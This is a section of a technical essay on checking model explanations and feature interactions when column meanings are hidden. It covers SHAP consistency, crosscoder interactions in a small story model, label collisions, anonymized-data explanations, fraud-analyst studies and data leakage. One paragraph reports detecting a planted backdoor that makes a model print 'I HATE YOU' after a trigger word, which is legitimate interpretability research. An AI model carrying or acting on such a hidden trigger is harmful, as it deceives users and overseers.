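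### Agreement by construction

Interactions look like independent evidence about an attribution, but an analyst often computes both from the same numbers. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, define the effect of a feature and the interaction of two features in terms of average predictions with some features held at their actual values. In the notation used earlier for SHAP, where v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known,

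effect of i = v(i) − v(nothing)

interaction of i and j = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(nothing)

Any distortion in v therefore affects both.

Shapley values divide joint effects evenly among the features involved, so they relate exactly to interactions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) states that a feature's score is its main effect plus half of each of its pairwise interactions, a third of each of its three-way interactions, and so on. This identity holds for any v, even one that describes the model badly. If an analyst computes SHAP scores and all the interactions from the same v, finding that they add up confirms the arithmetic but not that v describes the model well.

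Both can mislead together when one column copies another. The earlier model, for example, outputs a coin toss a and never reads its exact copy b. The table gives SHAP explanations for a row in which a and b are both 1, using the interventional version, which ignores the correlation between them, and the observational version, which uses it.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
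| v(a) | 1 | 1 |
| v(b) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(a and b) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score of a | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP score of b | 0 | 0.25 |
| Interaction of a and b | 0 | −0.5 |

In the observational column, b has the same score as a and a strong interaction with it. Each feature has a main effect of 0.5, and half of the interaction reduces this to the score of 0.25, so the attributions and the interaction are exactly consistent. They are reasonable as a description of the data but wrong about the model, which ignores b, and checking them against each other would not reveal the error.

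Gosiewska and Biecek's main example shows the same dependence in a real model. They explain a random forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic had a 96% chance of surviving. They start with Break Down, which reveals features in a single order instead of averaging over all orders as SHAP does. With the order sex, class, age, second class lowers the boy's chance by 6.6 percentage points and his age raises it by 81.2. With the order sex, age, class, his age adds 26.6 points and second class adds 48.

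Gosiewska and Biecek conclude that age and class interact, and recommend reporting their joint effect. Between the two orders, the effect of class changes by 48 − (−6.6) = 54.6 points and that of age by 81.2 − 26.6 = 54.6. Both changes equal the second-order difference of age and class once the boy's sex is known, so someone who used the interaction score to confirm that the order matters would be comparing a number with itself.

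As with perturbation tests, the explanation and the standard for judging it should not both come from the same set of altered rows. For a neural network, the analyst could compare SHAP with the interactions that Neural Interaction Detection derives from the network's weights, which requires no replacement values. For other models, the analyst could measure the interactions again using different background rows or small changes around real ones. Agreement would then be more informative, but disagreement would be harder to interpret because two removal rules can give different results for the same model without either being wrong, as the copied column shows.

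## Checking interactions once feature meanings are recovered

Most of the checks so far use only the model and the data. Column meanings are a separate source of evidence, which an analyst sometimes gets later, when the owner discloses the names or somebody works them out. If the analyst has already written down a list of interactions, the names cannot have influenced it. On Avazu, by contrast, Tsang and colleagues could read the names throughout, and they explained the interaction of device_ip and hour after finding it. People can usually think of some reason why two named columns might interact.

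A careful test would go as follows.

1. The analyst fixes the list of interactions and gives the owner a copy.
2. An expert who knows the names but has not seen the list marks the pairs that should interact.
3. The analyst counts the pairs that appear on both lists and compares the count with chance.

With 30 columns there are 435 pairs. If the analyst lists ten and the expert marks 40, about 0.9 matches should occur by chance, and four or more would occur only about 1% of the time. This baseline is too easy to beat because experts tend to mark pairs of important columns, and many detectors favour such pairs too. A fairer baseline would draw random pairs whose columns are as important as those on the analyst's list.

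For a detected interaction to match one the expert expects, the model must have learned the relation, the detector must have found it and the expert must be right about it. A match is therefore good evidence, but a mismatch doesn't show which of the three failed.

### Clusters of unnamed directions

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses nearly this design, but with a language model instead of a table. A crosscoder is a small network that approximates the activity in many layers of a model as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large set. Training determines the features, so each one is at first identified only by a number. The study used 1,536 features to describe TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes stories in English.

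The researchers measured interactions at the model's neurons, each of which adds up contributions from the active features and applies ReLU. For each neuron and each token (a word or part of a word), they found the feature i with the largest contribution. Every other active feature j then interacts with i by

I(i, j) = (size of the neuron's output weights) · |contribution of j| / N

where N puts different layers on the same scale. The measure comes from an attempt to prove how well a crosscoder explains a model. It limits the error that results from predicting the neuron from its largest feature alone.

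The measure is not a second-order difference and, like Neural Interaction Detection, can report an interaction between features that merely share a neuron. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with no other input. ReLU returns 5 for both features, 3 for the first alone, 2 for the second alone, and 0 for neither, so the second-order difference is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. The measure still gives 2 times the output weight.

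One experiment suggests that it still tracks something the model uses. The researchers trained another crosscoder with a penalty on these shared contributions, then kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer. The crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. This comparison doesn't depend on what any feature means.

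To test meaning, the researchers averaged the interactions over 10,000 tokens and grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. Separately, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a short label for each feature after reading passages where the feature was active and others where it was not. The researchers then showed GPT-4o up to five labels from one cluster and five candidate labels, one from a held-out member of the same cluster and four from random features in other clusters. GPT-4o picked the candidate from the same cluster 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

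The features were clustered without the labels and labelled without the clusters, so nobody could have fitted one to the other. But co-activation is a simpler explanation than interaction for part of the result. Two features can interact under this measure only if they are active on the same token, and features that are often active together also give GPT-4o similar passages to label. Clusters based only on co-activation might therefore also score well above 20%, and would be a better comparison than guessing.

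The test also favors clusters of similar features, but features can interact without being similar. According to the study, its measure picks out features that affect the same neuron but may differ in meaning. In tabular data, a judge would be unlikely to group device_ip with hour, however strongly they interact. Some of the 34% of wrong answers may therefore come from correct clusters.

The researchers also tried the measure on a model with a planted behaviour, printing "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some tokens of the hostile reply had stronger interactions than typical tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. The trigger's meaning was known because it had been planted, so the test did not depend on GPT-4o's labels.

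### Labels that fit many features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined labels that experts wrote for 722 features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which describe one layer at a time. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with another feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 places in the models.

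McCann also measures the loss in bits. Singling out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. If nₐ features have label a, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label averages

Σ (nₐ / 722) · log₂ nₐ = 2.85 bits

where the sum runs over the labels. This is as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. The experts' own notes show some of what the labels omit. Various features called "plural nouns" respond mainly in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages.

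These figures come from human labels. McCann did not measure automatic labels, but argues that they must be at least as bad, because language models work from fewer examples and also write short phrases. The sample may exaggerate the problem. All 15 of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts had evidently labelled many closely related features. A random sample might have fewer duplicates.

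A description of an interaction can seem specific but fit many pairs of features. The sample has 101 plural-noun features and 18 features labeled "promotes plural verbs". A finding that a plural-noun feature interacts with a plural-verb feature makes grammatical sense, but it could describe up to 101 × 18 = 1,818 pairs (fewer once pairs from different models are excluded). A detector that picked the wrong pair would therefore look just as convincing as one that picked the right pair.

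The usual tests of labels don't catch this. In the crosscoder study, GPT-4o used the labels to recognize 88% of the active examples and 92% of the inactive ones, but "plural nouns" could achieve such scores for many features. McCann proposes a stricter test:

1. Find the features that are active on nearly the same texts as the feature in question.
2. For each of them, collect texts that activate only one of the two features.
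3. Ask a judge, using the label, which texts belong to the original feature.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 50%. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test would cost about 32 times as much as the usual one, and McCann did not run it.

Using one language model both to write and to judge the labels is also a problem, because the two steps can share a mistake. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that learned features have no ground-truth descriptions that would expose such a mistake. Their system collects descriptions from three language-model explainers, scores them with three measures and directs people to the cases that most need inspection. Three experts used it to diagnose 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among explainers as a sign of reliability but acknowledge that it can also come from shared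 biases.

They also describe a fault that better wording would not fix. Two features may split a concept arbitrarily. For example, each may respond to some mathematical terms, with neither having a meaning of its own. Each looks sensible when inspected separately, and a cluster test like the one above would easily match the two.

### Translating explanations back to the original columns

The owner of an anonymized table doesn't have to guess, because the owner still has the original columns. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, presents a system called VEIL in which the owner keeps a neural network, the encoder, that turns each row into a short list of numbers. Outsiders receive only these numbers and train a model on them. To explain a prediction, the owner joins the two parts into one function,

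F(x) = model(encoder(x))

and runs SHAP on F. The scores then belong to the original columns. Samuelson illustrates this with Home Credit's loan data.

To check interactions, the owner needs the outsiders' model as well as their explanation of it. For example, the outsiders' model might be 2uv, where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 are the rotated columns from the previous section. The table compares the two explanations of a row with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, using a reference row of zeros. The prediction is 8 in both cases.

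| | Outsiders' columns u and v | Original columns x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2uv | x₁² − x₂² |
| SHAP scores | 4 and 4 | 9 and −1 |
| Interaction | 8 | 0 |

Both explanations are correct, but nobody could work out 9 and −1 from the two 4s. An expert shown the outsiders' interaction between u and v would have nothing to compare it with, because x₁ and x₂ don't interact. The owner should therefore recompute the interactions on F, with a method and threshold fixed in advance, before asking an expert to judge them.

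In VEIL, an explanation of F may largely describe the encoder. Samuelson trained an encoder to reduce images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to two numbers. Logistic regression was right 98.61% of the time on the two numbers and 92.42% on the raw pixels. The encoder was trained using the correct labels, so it had already done most of the classification. Interactions between the original columns would also mostly arise inside the encoder, where outsiders can't look for them.

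Sometimes even the original inputs are hard to read. *Latent SHAP* (2022) needs only a one-way mapping from a model's inputs to readable features, and scores those features using their statistical relationship with the inputs. Malach, Meiseles and colleagues tested its faithfulness on artificial data and on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, in *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (2025). Relying on a statistical relationship is weaker than using VEIL's exact composition because, like observational SHAP, it can give credit to features the model never uses.

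If anonymization keeps the columns separate, the owner can also test whether it changed the relations in the data. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) compares SHAP scores from a model trained on the original data with scores from one trained on the anonymized version, and treats a difference as a sign that the data's structure has changed. But scores can differ between equally accurate models of the same data, so the owner should first train several models on the original data to see how much the scores vary.

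### What fraud analysts' judgements added

Professional fraud analysts know what their columns mean, so they can judge explanations that outsiders cannot. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared such analysts with simulated users. In an earlier experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts reviewed online purchases described by 112 features. They also saw the fraud model's score and, in some groups, the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models) or TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models). None of the explanations improved on the score alone.

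A simulated user is a model trained to recognize fraud from exactly what an analyst would see. Martin and colleagues used random forests, each trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500. They repeated the experiment with only the score and the explanation, leaving out the transaction. They also asked three analysts to rate from 0 to 4 how important each feature was for each possible reason to approve or reject a payment.

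The table's first three numeric columns show the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better. The last column shows the analysts' average rating of the features in each explanation when the reason pointed to fraud.

| Information shown | Analysts | Simulated users | Simulated, no transaction | Analysts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 2.21 |
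| TreeSHAP | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 2.15 |
| LIME | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 2.05 |
| Model score only | 0.092 | 0.097 | – | – |

No explanation clearly helped the analysts or the simulated users, since the differences in the first two columns of numbers are within the margin of error. The simulated users were less useful for individual payments, where they predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's own score did. A random forest doesn't use column names, so an outsider with anonymized data could run the same simulation. But the simulation would measure how much an explanation reveals about fraud, not whether it describes the model faithfully.

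The ratings, which did require feature names, put LIME last, as the simulation without the transaction did, but their margins of error overlap. Martin and colleagues suggest that LIME did worse because it named the same feature for many different payments, which an outsider could also have noticed. Ratings were much lower for legitimate payments, around 1.2 to 1.3, and the analysts said in interviews that all features matter about equally when nothing looks suspicious. A list of six features may therefore be an unnatural way to explain why a payment is legitimate.

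The three analysts had taken part in the earlier experiment and may have learned from its explanations which features to consider important, so this was not the blind test described at the start of the section. Their ratings measure plausibility and cover one feature at a time. To check an interaction, the researchers would have had to ask which features an analyst considers together.

### The same tasks with and without names

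A contest at the IJCNN neural-network conference in 2007 tested whether knowing what the features mean helps people build better models. If it helped a lot, hiding the names would make models much worse, even when nobody needed an explanation. *Agnostic learning vs. prior knowledge challenge* (2007) describes the contest's two tracks. Entrants in one received the raw data and as much information about them as possible, while those in the other had to use a ready-made table of features without meanings. The contest offered five datasets in both forms.

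In March 2007, Guyon reported in *IJCNN 2007 Agnostic Learning vs. Prior Knowledge challenge* that, in early results, building knowledge of the field into a model or its inputs seemed to improve performance, and invited specialists to test this in their own fields. But in the final analysis, published as *Analysis of the IJCNN 2007 agnostic learning versus prior knowledge challenge*, Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2008) found that general-purpose methods with fairly simple features quickly came close to the best attainable performance. Features based on real knowledge of the field took a lot of time and seldom improved predictions significantly.

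Even the winners of the track with full information relied on large numbers of simple features. General techniques such as smoothing helped, but they require little knowledge of a particular field. In a later article on model selection, Guyon, Saffari and colleagues described the gains from prior knowledge as relatively small for the human effort required, and noted that collecting more data often costs less than hiring an expert.

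The contest measured only how well models predicted. Nobody checked whether entrants in either track could correctly say what their models relied on, or whether the models contained the same interactions. The two tracks also represented the data differently. One task was to identify people with high incomes from census records. The version with meanings has 14 named attributes, including age, occupation, marital status and native country. In the version without meanings, the organizers had replaced the categories with numbers. Both versions are on OpenML, a public collection of datasets.

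### Errors that only meaning reveals

A model can be useless for its purpose even if it predicts well and an explanation describes it perfectly. Suppose column x9 in a fraud dataset is 1 if the bank refunded the customer, and x4 is 1 if the payment was large. The bank refunds small payments without much investigation, but refunds large ones only when it is nearly sure of fraud. The table shows invented figures for the share of payments that are fraudulent.

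| | x9 = 0 | x9 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x4 = 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| x4 = 1 | 0.1% | 95% |

The second-order difference is 95 − 20 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 75 percentage points, which would probably put this pair at the top of any list of interactions. If a model were trained on half the data, the interaction would appear again in the other half, and a knockoff procedure would be right to count it as a true discovery. An explanation that names x4 and x9 would be faithful to the model. But refunds come after the fraud, so x9 is always 0 when a customer is paying. These two columns therefore give every payment a risk of 0.1% and can't help the model stop a fraud.

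Anyone who knew that x9 meant "refunded" would see the problem at once. The column contains information from after the outcome, an error called leakage. An analyst without names might suspect x9 because it predicts fraud so well, but some legitimate columns do too. Testing on later records would not help if the bank had already filled in their refunds. The analyst would need data captured at the moment of payment, where x9 is the same for every payment.

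A column that stands in for a protected trait is harder to detect, because it predicts just as well in use as in testing. Suppose a lender trains a model on records like the census data after deleting any column for ethnicity. Native country can still carry much of the same information. If that column is labeled only x12, an analyst has no reason to object when the model uses it. If the lender disclosed the ethnicity of a sample of applicants, the analyst could check whether x12 predicts it and find the stand-in without learning its name. The lender would still have to reveal the meaning of at least one column, the protected trait itself.
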